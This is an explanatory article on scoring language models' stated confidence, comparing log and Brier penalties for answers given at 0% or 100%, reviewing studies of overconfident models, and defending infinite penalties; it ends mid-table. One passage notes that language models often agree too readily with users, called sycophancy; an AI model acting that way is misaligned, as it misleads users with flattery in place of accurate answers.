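# Log-score penalties when language models state 0% or 100% confidence

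## What is being scored when a model says how sure it is?

Researchers who test language models often ask for both an answer and the probability that it is right. The literature calls this probability verbalized confidence. A plainer term is stated confidence, which also covers a model's forecasts of how likely an event is. Developers want these figures because software can act on them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that pass a difficult question to a stronger model or a person when the first model reports that it is probably wrong.

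To test whether the figures deserve that trust, an evaluator compares each one with what turned out to be true and computes a penalty, commonly with the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite for a wrong answer stated at 100%, and one infinite penalty makes the average over a whole test infinite. Language models sometimes state 100% for wrong answers, so an evaluator who wants to use the logarithmic score has to decide how to handle them.

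### One item, two penalties

ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. One asks for the fifth word of chapter seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. Each question is followed by instructions to give a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty and 25 means a random guess. If the model picks A and writes 75, dividing by 100 gives p = 0.75. A grader then compares the letter with the answer key and records y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong.

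The scoring rule uses only p and y, so it scores a single yes/no claim, that the model's answer is right. It doesn't use how likely the model thought each of the three rejected options was, because the model never said. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents forecast events, has the same restriction on its multiple-choice questions. Its interface records only the selected option and a confidence, so when the selection is wrong, the score uses the complement, 1 − p.

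Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what turned out true:

log loss = −ln p if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0.

Its unit is the nat, and lower is better. (Some evaluators drop the minus sign, WorldReasoner among them, and then higher is better.) The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)².

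Lower Brier scores are also better, and they lie between 0 and 1. If option A is right, the item above has a log score of −ln 0.75 = 0.288 nats and a Brier score of 0.25² = 0.0625. If A is wrong, the log score is −ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats and the Brier score is 0.75² = 0.5625. The evaluator averages each score over all items.

Studies also have to decide how to score responses without a usable figure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score them as a random answer at 25%, reasoning that leaving them out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves them out.

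At higher stated figures the two rules come apart:

| Stated confidence | Log loss if wrong | Log loss if right | Brier if wrong | Brier if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.105 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.0001 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.000001 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each additional nine in the stated confidence adds another 2.30 nats (the natural logarithm of 10) to the log loss of a wrong answer, without limit. Under the Brier score, each additional nine adds less than the one before, and going from 99.9% to 100% adds only 0.002. The table also applies when the model states a figure near 0% and the answer is right. For example, stating 1% for a right answer gives a log loss of 4.61 nats. A certain error is an item on which the model stated 100% and was wrong, or stated 0% and was right.

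The small penalties in the columns for right answers matter because most answers given at 99% confidence should be right. Moving from 99% to 99.9% cuts the penalty for a right answer by 0.009 nats and raises the penalty for a wrong one by 2.30. This improves the average score only if the model gets more than about 254 such answers right for each one it gets wrong, a success rate above 99.6%. Under the Brier score, the break-even rate is 99.45%. Both rates lie between 99% and 99.9% because both scoring rules give the best expected score to a model that states its true success rate.

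### Why the honest figure is the cheapest

Let q be the probability that the answer is right, given all the information the model has, and let p be the probability it states. A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, stating p = q minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other p gives a higher expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of the property.

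Both rules pass, and the proof takes a few lines. With probability q the answer is right and the log loss is −ln p; otherwise it is −ln(1 − p). The expected log loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and its derivative with respect to p is

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

For p between 0 and 1, the denominator is positive, so the sign depends only on p − q. The expected loss falls while p is below q and rises once p is above it, so the only minimum is at p = q. If q is less than 1, a report of 100% has an infinite expected loss because there is some chance of an infinite loss. If q is exactly 1, the expected loss is −ln p and 100% is the best report. Likewise, a report of 0% has an infinite expected loss unless q is exactly 0, in which case it is the best report. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this proof for a language model's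 stated confidence, with the signs reversed because the score is used as a reward in training.

For the Brier score the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

with derivative 2(p − q). This is again negative below q and positive above it, and here the endpoints cause no trouble.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once the model has written its answer, the answer is either right or wrong. The uncertainty in q belongs to a predictor with limited information or computation. Nobody can observe q for a single question, but a proper score doesn't require it. The evaluator needs only the stated confidence p and the outcome y, and honest reports still receive the lowest average penalty over many questions.

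### What a dishonest figure costs

Subtracting the expected loss of the honest report from that of the report actually made gives the expected-loss gap, the price of stating p where q would have been honest. Under the log score the gap is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Under the Brier score nearly everything cancels and the gap is (p − q)², the squared distance, as *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) also notes.

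If an answer has q = 0.9, a model that states 81% and a model that states 99% are both off by nine percentage points, and the Brier penalty is 0.0081 for each. The log penalty is 0.031 nats for 81% and 0.144 nats for 99%, nearly five times as much. If the model rounds up to 100%, the Brier penalty is 0.01 and the log penalty is infinite.

When the reported probability p is close to the honest figure q, the log gap is approximately (p − q)² divided by 2q(1 − q), which is the Brier gap multiplied by 1/(2q(1 − q)). This factor is 2 when q is 50%, about 50 when q is 99%, and grows without limit as q approaches 0% or 100%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the two rules at a true probability of 0.001 and multiplies the Brier values by the ratio of the two curvatures, about 500 in nats, before plotting them together. Both rules therefore give the best score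 to the same report, but their penalties for other reports can differ by orders of magnitude.

### The base-rate reference

A mean log loss of 0.5 or a mean Brier score of 0.2 is hard to interpret on its own, because harder questions raise both scores for every forecaster. The usual reference is a forecaster who states the overall success rate r on every question. Its mean Brier score is r(1 − r), and its mean log loss is −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r). For a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly, these are 0.21 and 0.611 nats. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes this reference as the score of the best constant forecast, chosen after the fact. A model that scores worse than this base-rate reference would have scored better by stating r every time.

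Dimitriadis and colleagues apply it to four published forecasts of solar flares, for which the reference scores 0.211 under Brier and 0.614 under the log score. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast has a better Brier score than the reference, at 0.184, but its mean log score is infinite.

ConfidenceBench uses a different baseline, a guesser who picks among four options at random and states 25% confidence, for an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of its fifteen models do worse than that. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.191, but it answered 67.3% of the questions correctly, and the base-rate reference, which comes from stating 67.3% on every question, is 0.220. Its stated confidences therefore carried information about which answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 55.3% correctly and scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.247 it would have scored by stating 55% on every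 question.

Two other measures are often reported alongside these scores, but neither is proper. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the distance between each group's mean confidence and its success rate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this error is zero for the base-rate forecaster. A model can therefore get the best possible value even if its stated confidences leave out all the information it has about individual items. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidences, and Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) stress in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that it cannot distinguish well-scaled probabilities from overconfident ones in the same order.

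### Written figures and token probabilities

Machine-learning researchers train and test models with log loss all the time and seldom meet an infinite value. The reason lies in where their probabilities come from. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each z and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is always greater than zero. So every token gets some probability, however small, and no token gets all of it. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) treats this as a limitation, since some applications need exact zeros, but for the log score it is a safeguard. (Computers round, and in 32-bit arithmetic a lead of about 17 in z over a single rival already produces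 a probability of exactly 1. Software can avoid this by computing the logarithm directly from the z values.)

An evaluator can derive a confidence from these token probabilities. One method in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and divides the probability of the token "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False". *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. It also requires both kinds of confidence to refer to the answer the model gave, not the reference answer. In exact arithmetic, either method gives a figure strictly between 0 and 1, so the log loss may be large but is finite.

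A written "100%" has no such protection. The softmax may have given the characters "100" a probability of 0.6 and spread the rest over "95" and "98", but the evaluator reads the written "100" as the number 1 and ignores the 0.6. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes taking the written figure at face value as the standard approach, and proposes instead to average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This produces a continuous scale instead of a handful of round numbers, and in exact arithmetic the average stays below 100% as long as any lower figure has some probability. The method requires access to the token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold, so only the written figure is available for many of the models that people most want to evaluate.

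The scale in the prompt also matters. On a scale of whole percentages, the nearest alternative to 100% is 99%, which carries a penalty of 4.61 nats when the answer is wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 10, with 10 defined as certainty that the answer is correct, so the nearest alternative is 90%. A model that is 97% confident cannot report that figure on this scale. Under the Brier score it should write 10, because 100% is closer to 97% than 90% is. Under the unmodified log score it should write 9, even if it were 99.9% confident.

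## How often do language models state 0% or 100%, and how often are they wrong?

Log loss is infinite only when a model states 100% for a false claim or 0% for a true one, but most published counts don't separate out answers of exactly 0% or 100%. Researchers usually report the share of answers above 80% or 90% confidence, or only the mean confidence, so readers often have to infer how many of these errors there were.

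If a model answers in whole numbers from 0 to 100, a mean above 99 implies a minimum share of answers at exactly 100. When a share s of the answers is at 100 and the rest are at 99 or lower, the mean can't exceed 99 + s. A mean of 99.9 therefore requires about nine answers in ten to be exactly 100, while a mean of 98.8 is possible with none.

### Six frontier models and a folder of documents

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested one flagship model from each of six laboratories on 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, asking each question three times. The models worked as agents with tools to search and read the files. In the clean condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the buried condition it also held many irrelevant ones. Each response had to contain an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list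 of evidence files.

In the buried condition, the six models gave 167 wrong answers with a readable confidence. Of these, 120 were at 80 or above, including 86 at 90 or above, and 15 were below 50. The table shows all answers at 90 or above, with the number of wrong ones calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Clean: answers at 90–100 | Mean stated | Wrong | Buried: answers at 90–100 | Mean stated | Wrong |
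|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 123 | 98.5 | 21 | 118 | 98.4 | 22 |
| Fable 5 | 97 | 94.5 | 5 | 81 | 93.5 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98 | 94.8 | 7 | 85 | 93.1 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 105 | 94.4 | 5 | 76 | 94.0 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 122 | 99.9 | 18 | 103 | 99.0 | 21 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 104 | 97.6 | 15 | 101 | 97.4 | 22 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro's results come closest to giving an exact count of 100% answers. Its mean confidence over 122 clean answers was 99.9%, so even if that figure was rounded up from 99.85%, at least 104 of the answers were at exactly 100%. Eighteen of the 122 were wrong, but Sánchez doesn't report how many of those were at 100%. The number could be zero only if every wrong answer was at exactly 99% and every right answer was at 100%. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be at 100%, the model was wrong at 100% confidence about 15 times.

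GPT-5.6-sol also put all its clean answers at 90 or above, but a mean of 98.5 doesn't prove that any of them was at 100. Its stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty. On an easier quiz about reading charts, with 102 scored answers, it stated 97.9 on average and was right 97.1% of the time. On the documents it stated about 98 in both conditions, but was right only 82.9% of the time in one and 78.9% in the other. Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max were much better calibrated. In the clean condition their top-range answers averaged 94 to 95 and were right 93% to 95% of the time.

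Sánchez's automatic grader marked some right answers as wrong because of their format, for example "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". A provisional regrading lowered the share of wrong answers at 80 or above from 72% to about half. Many confident errors remain, but the exact rate depends on the grader, and 41 questions are too few to rank the models.

### Small models near the top of the scale

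Small models state high confidence even when most of their answers are wrong. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited Apple's on-device model for developers, which has roughly 3 billion parameters. On 2,900 answers to trivia and exam questions, its mean stated confidence was 98.8 and the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than the 0.5 that random figures would produce. Of all the answers, 67.9% were both wrong and stated with a confidence of at least 80.

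The study counts a stated confidence of 80% or more as confident, and the mean confidence is too low to prove that any answers were given at exactly 100%. Even without such answers, the log score would be very poor. A model that stated 99% every time and was wrong on 67.9% of the questions would have a mean log loss of about 3.1 nats, compared with 0.63 if it had stated its actual accuracy of 32.1% every time.

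Pandey and colleagues also asked 110 questions built on a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model rejected or declined 30.9% of them and answered the other 69.1% at a confidence of 80 or more. No answer to such a question can be right, so any answer given at 100% would be wrong. Three other small models answered between 7.3% and 26.4% of these questions with that much confidence. But on the factual questions, one of the three, Gemma-3-4B, was confident and wrong almost as often as Apple's model (66.0%).

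In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B-it, an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations). A minimal prompt asked for an answer followed by a confidence percentage. The ceiling rate, meaning the share of answers given with near-maximum confidence, was 97.7%, and accuracy was 57.2%. At most 23 answers were below the ceiling and 428 were wrong, so at least 405 wrong answers were at the ceiling. Cacioli also cites his earlier work, which found ceiling rates above 90% in instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. These rates include answers near the maximum, so they are not counts of exact 100s.

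Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, report only mean confidence for five models. They asked for confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1 in their main prompt and as a percentage in a second. Each model answered 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, under each version of the task prompt. The models answered 16% to 29% correctly, and their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. These figures put the mean confidence of Gemma-3-4B, the least accurate model, near 94%. Every model was also overconfident with the percentage prompt.

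The token probabilities for the same questions were 25 to 60 points lower on average than the written figures, so the models' output distributions contained uncertainty that the written figures left out. On four easier benchmarks, the two kinds of confidence usually differed little in calibration, and sometimes the written figures were better calibrated. A high rate of confident errors on a hard test can't be assumed to hold on an easy one.

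### A handful of values

Stated figures also cluster on a few numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98) when it labelled the sentiment of 872 sentences from film reviews. More than half of its answers were at 95. The prompt asked for a label and a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer was to be true. Across four classification tasks, the five most common values covered 92% of this model's answers and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. These shares changed little, to 89% and 90%, when the models were allowed to reason first.

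Qwen3-32B never stated 100% on the film reviews, so its log loss there was finite without any adjustment. When the researchers repeated the test with a scale from 0 to 9, the model used seven values, and most of its answers were 8 or 9. They divided the answers by 9 to get probabilities, so a 9 became exactly 1. Changing the scale therefore took the model from no answers at 100% to many on the same sentences. The penalty is infinite for a wrong 9 and 2.20 nats for a wrong 8.

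A model's confidence can also be recorded as 0% or 100% when it answers in words. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, let models choose among seven expressions from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly from 0 to 1. "Very low" therefore became 0% and "very high" became 100%, although few people would take either phrase to mean certainty. This conversion does little harm under the Brier score, which the study uses. Under the log score, a wrong answer rated "very high" or a correct one rated "very low" would receive an infinite penalty, even though the model had written no number.

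When Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B-it to state better confidence figures, he avoided 0% and 100% as targets. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, with 5% for none and 95% for all ten. After training, the model stated 5% on 494 of the 1,000 test questions and 95% on 498. It was right on 22.3% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77.1% of those where it stated 95%.

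These answers have a mean log loss of about 0.72 nats, slightly worse than the base-rate reference of 0.69. The stated confidences separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but were too extreme. If the targets had been the raw proportions, 0% and 100%, the same pattern of answers would have included about 224 errors stated with complete certainty.

### What a rounded 100% can excuse

A model that states 100% may be rounding up from a slightly lower confidence. If the prompt asks for a whole percentage, the closest a model can get to 99.6% is 100%. When the answer is wrong, the log-score penalty is 5.52 nats at 99.6% but infinite at 100%. Some prompts, such as ConfidenceBench's, rule out this interpretation by defining 100 as complete certainty, but many give only the allowed range.

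A model that rounds honestly to whole percentages should state 100% only when it puts the probability at 99.5% or more, so at most one in 200 of its answers at 100% should be wrong in the long run. An evaluator can check the model's error rate against this limit. Coarser scales allow a higher error rate. The table gives the limit for each of the scales above, for the 0-to-10 scale of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, and for a 1-to-5 scale spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

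| Scale | Next figure below 100% | Log loss if wrong at that figure | Highest error rate at the top that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 99% | 4.61 | 0.5% |
| Multiples of 5% | 95% | 3.00 | 2.5% |
| 0 to 10 | 90% | 2.30 | 5% |
| 0 to 9, divided by 9 | 88.9% | 2.20 | 5.6% |
| Seven expressions | 83.3% | 1.79 | 8.3% |
| 1 to 5 | 75% | 1.39 | 12.5% |

The row for multiples of 5% matters even when the prompt allows every whole number, because models tend to state round figures. A model that in practice states either 95 or 100 might write 100 for any probability above 97.5%.

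Rounding can't account for most of the errors described above. At least 41% of Gemma 3 4B-it's answers at the ceiling were wrong. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave 104 answers at 100. If its confidence was accurate before rounding, rounding to whole percentages would produce at most about half an error among them, and rounding to multiples of 5% at most two or three. The estimate of 15 is far higher, though it assumes that wrong answers were as likely as right ones to be at 100. Rounding is a reasonable explanation for a model that is wrong at 100% only once in several hundred answers, and the infinite penalty is then due more to the coarse scale than to the model.

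*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested the model Qwen3-4B on short stories in which the evidence determines how confident it should be. In one, a pencil is in the red, the white or the blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Nothing favours either remaining box, so the probability that it is in the blue one is 50%. The prompt asked for a confidence score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain), and the model wrote 5 in 80% of the 300 stories that left the answer open. It wrongly expressed certainty much less often in words, doing so in 14% of those stories when it had to complete a sentence about the pencil and in 27% when the prompt offered "I don't know" as a response.

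A weakness of the numeric prompt is that it asked for a score without first asking for an answer, so a model could in principle write 5 because it is certain that the story doesn't settle the question. But the scores were also hard to change by altering the model's internal activity. Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified 20 internal features, which are patterns of activity that push the model towards words like "might". This corrected about 94% of the 34 wrong answers in words, but only 1 of the 241 wrong scores of 5. The model had given the token "5" an average probability of 0.95 on those 241 items.

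Excluding 100% from the scale prevents infinite penalties for wrong answers but doesn't make the model less overconfident. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two models of about 3 billion parameters to answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 99. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, the expected calibration error was still 49 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 57 points for Llama-3.2-3B. The scale also includes 0, so a right answer rated 0 would receive an infinite penalty.

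### Rating every option, and where 0% comes from

A model that picks its most likely answer has little reason to rate it at 0%, because the most likely of four options has a probability of at least 25%. Sánchez's agents gave 1,454 answers with a readable confidence across both conditions, and only 27 had a confidence below 60%. Three of those 27 were right, and the published means show that two of these three had confidences of 40% and 45%. So at most one correct answer in the study could have had a stated confidence of 0%.

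A model is naturally more likely to state 0% when it rates answers it wouldn't choose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had six open-weight models rate all four options, one at a time, for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark. Exactly one option is right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. In one version, the researchers presented the option as the model's own earlier reply and asked how confident it was, from 0% to 100%, that its answer was correct. In the other, they put the option in the user's message and asked about "the answer" instead of "your answer".

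Averaged over the models, the totals for options presented as the model's own ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on whether the researchers measured confidence as a written percentage, as one of the seven expressions, or from the token probability of "true". When the same options were presented as the user's, the totals ranged from about 135% to 243%. The models were overconfident in both cases, but considerably more so when the options were presented as their own. With written percentages, the average difference was 18 points per option, ranging from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, a proprietary model that the researchers tested separately, the difference was 11 points.

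Language models often agree too readily with users, which researchers call sycophancy. If sycophancy had dominated here, the user's answers would have received the higher figures. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the opposite result to a kind of self-consistency, in which the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. The researchers had placed all four options there themselves, including those the model wouldn't have picked, so the label alone was enough to raise the figures. The change from "your answer" to "the answer" may also have contributed.

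Totals like these lead to large penalties under the log score even when no single figure is 0% or 100%. A total of 315% spread evenly over four options is 79% each. The penalty is then 0.24 nats for the one right option and 1.56 for each of the three wrong ones. The mean is 1.2 nats per option, compared with 0.56 if the model had stated 25% for each. If a model states 100% for two options of the same question, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

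When options were presented as the user's, some wrong ones received confidences close to 0%, while the same options presented as the model's own received up to 60%. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rates them well will often state figures near 0%. The risk is an exact 0% for the option that turns out to be right. An evaluator who presents options as the user's to avoid overconfidence should therefore expect fewer wrong answers near 100% and more figures near 0%.

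Event forecasts raise the same issue, because the question fixes which event the probability refers to and many events are unlikely. Suppose a model assigns a 0.4% chance to each of 250 events, and these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but it rounds to whole percentages and so reports 0% every time. On average one of the events will happen. If the events are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one happens, which would make the model's mean log loss infinite.

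## Why is the penalty for a wrong 100% infinite, and can that be defended?

As the stated confidence p approaches 100%, the log loss of a wrong answer, −ln(1 − p), grows without limit, so infinity is the only value that continues the trend at 100%. If an evaluator used any finite penalty there and left the rest of the rule unchanged, the rule would no longer be proper, because a model close enough to certainty would have a lower expected loss from stating 100% than from stating its true belief. With an infinite penalty, even a model that is 99.9999% sure of its answer does better to state that figure than to state 100%.

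A single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the mean log loss infinite, so a model with one such error scores the same as a model with fifty. Longer tests make an infinite mean more likely. If a model has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of such an error on each question, its chance of making at least one is 18% on a test of 200 questions, 63% on 1,000 and 99.3% on 5,000. More data can't remove the infinity, because this model's expected loss per question is infinite, and a finite mean on a short test is therefore misleading.

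### How the theory admits an infinite score

Properness is defined by comparing expected scores, so infinite scores need careful handling. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so the penalty is minus infinity. It calls a score for yes/no forecasts regular if it is finite everywhere, except possibly when the forecast is 0% and the event happens or 100% and it doesn't. An honest forecaster states 0% or 100% only when certain, and if that certainty is right, the infinite penalty has probability zero. The expected score then includes infinity times zero, which has no fixed value. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* avoids this product by summing only over outcomes with nonzero probability.

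Gneiting and Raftery prove that a regular score is proper exactly when a convex curve generates it. Let G(p) be the expected reward of an honest forecaster whose belief is p. The reward for stating p and being wrong is then

G(p) − p G′(p),

which is the height at which the tangent to the curve at p crosses the vertical line at 0%. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a shallow bowl. Its tangent at 100% has a slope of 1 and crosses the line at −1, so a wrong 100% costs 1. For the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This bowl is also shallow, with a depth of 0.693 at 50%, but its sides become vertical at the two ends. A vertical tangent at 100% never crosses the line at 0%, so the penalty has no finite value, although an honest forecaster's expected loss never exceeds 0.693 nats.

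The theorem shows that a proper scoring rule can have an infinite penalty. The bounded Brier score is also proper, so preferring an infinite penalty requires a reason other than properness.

### The record as a likelihood

Statisticians compare hypotheses by their likelihood, the probability each one assigned to the observed data. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood for a yes/no outcome, as Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) note in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. If the items on a test are treated as independent, the likelihood for the whole test is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the true outcomes. Suppose a model states 90% and is right, 80% and is right, and 70% and is wrong. The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, and its negative logarithm is 1.53 nats, the sum of the three log losses. If the model had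 stated 100% for the wrong answer, the product would be zero and the total log loss infinite, however many right answers followed.

This link gives differences in log loss a meaning that differences in Brier score lack. If two models answer the same 200 questions with mean log losses of 0.50 and 0.52, the totals differ by 4 nats, and the record is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable under the first model's figures as under the second's. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, the amount by which the record should multiply the odds of the first model's figures being right rather than the second's. Apart from changes of scale, the log score is the only proper rule that agrees with it. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* also concludes that, once outcomes are known, the quadratic (Brier) score and the spherical score, another bounded proper rule,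 rank forecasters poorly compared with the log score.

The hypothesis being tested is that every outcome had exactly the probability the model stated, and a single wrong answer given at 100% disproves it. Evaluators of language models rarely believe this hypothesis to begin with. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, was so overconfident on Sánchez's buried documents that its figures could be rejected as literal probabilities without any such error. Evaluators want to know how far off a model's figures are and whether another model's are better. If both models have a likelihood of zero, their Bayes factor is zero divided by zero, which is undefined and can't be used to compare them. The argument justifies an infinite penalty for a forecaster whose figures are a scientific claim about the outcomes. Even then, the answer key must be free of errors, since one wrong entry can refute a forecaster who was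 right.

### A bettor who stakes everything

Gneiting and Raftery trace the log score back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. In *Rational Decisions* (1992), a reprint based on a 1951 lecture, Good suggested a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and mentioned a connection with information theory. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), Kelly worked out what the logarithm means for a gambler.

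Kelly's gambler receives tips about baseball games over a noisy wire and can bet on them at even money. Suppose each tip is right with probability 0.9. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.8 per bet and reaches 357 times the starting sum after ten bets. But the gambler has only a 35% chance of having any money left by then, and one who keeps betting everything indefinitely will be, in Kelly's words, "broke with probability one". Kelly therefore maximizes the expected logarithm of capital, which makes capital grow fastest in the long run. At even money, this means betting a fraction 2q − 1 of the capital, where q is the probability that the tip is right. In this example the fraction is 80%, and a gambler who wins nine of ten bets ends with about 40 times the starting sum.

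The connection with stated confidence is easiest to see if the gambler always bets the whole capital but divides it, putting a share p on "right" and 1 − p on "wrong". A share of 90% on "right" and 10% on "wrong" has the same effect as staking 80% and keeping 20%. At even money, capital is multiplied by 2p if the answer is right and by 2(1 − p) if it is wrong. The logarithm of the capital therefore changes by

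ln 2 − log loss

at each item. A stated confidence of 75% turns 100 dollars into 150 or 50. A stated 100% turns them into 200 or nothing, and a gambler with nothing can't place another bet. Other odds don't change the comparison. Kelly shows that when the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should ignore the posted odds and divide the money in proportion to the true probabilities.

Kelly notes that all this depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings. In his example, the gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest what he wins. The gambler should then put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. At even money, he would stake the same dollar whether his side had a 51% or a 99% chance of winning, so his stake would show only which side he favoured. Buja and colleagues find the same behaviour in a loss equal to the distance |y − p|, which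 a forecaster minimizes on average by stating 100% for any probability above 50%.

Most uses of a language model are more like betting a dollar each week. If a model answers a thousand unrelated questions and one confident answer is wrong, that error adds to the total damage, but the other 999 answers keep their value. Compounding capital is a better analogy for a long task in which each step builds on the last, because one unchecked mistake can destroy all the earlier work. An infinite penalty describes that kind of ruin. For a quiz, the betting analogy explains what the log score measures, but it doesn't show that an evaluator should care about it.

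### An average over decision thresholds

A defence based on decisions is closer to how people use stated confidence. Suppose an operator accepts a model's answer when the stated confidence is above a threshold c, and otherwise has a person check it. Let the loss be c for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − c for checking a right one. (Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so they can be scaled to add up to 1.) If the answer is right with probability q, the average loss is (1 − q)c for accepting it and q(1 − c) for checking it, so accepting is better exactly when q is above c. A threshold of 90% suits an operator for whom accepting a wrong answer is 9 times as bad as a needless check, and a threshold of 99% suits one for whom it is 99 times as bad.

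*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) introduced a way to compare forecasters that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple two-way decisions like this one. Buja and colleagues present the underlying result as a mixture, in which essentially every proper score adds up the operator's costs over all thresholds, with some weight w(c) on each. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof under restrictive assumptions.

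The infinite penalty follows directly. A wrong answer stated at p passes every threshold below p and costs c at each of them, so its total penalty is the integral of c·w(c) from 0 to p. The log score has the weight w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). The c cancels, leaving

∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − p).

A right answer stated with confidence p falls short of every threshold c above p and is penalized 1 − c at each. Integrating these penalties with the same weight as before gives −ln p. A constant weight of 2 instead gives the Brier score, which is p² for a wrong answer and (1 − p)² for a right one.

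The cost at any single threshold is never more than 1, so the penalty is infinite only because of the weights. Each additional nine adds 2.30 nats, which is the contribution of one band of thresholds, such as those between 90% and 99%. The log score gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in the cost ratio, however large the ratio becomes.

Other weights give other proper scores. Buja and colleagues describe a family with w(c) = c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), in which the log score has α = β = 0 and the Brier score has α = β = 1. The table shows the penalty for a wrong answer under four rules in this family, as a multiple of each rule's penalty for a wrong 50%. Boosting loss comes from a method that combines many weak classifiers into one.

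| Rule | Weight on threshold c, up to a constant | Wrong at 90% | Wrong at 99% | Wrong at 99.9% | Wrong at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting loss (α = β = −½) | 1/(c(1 − c))^(3/2) | 3.0 | 9.9 | 31.6 | infinite |
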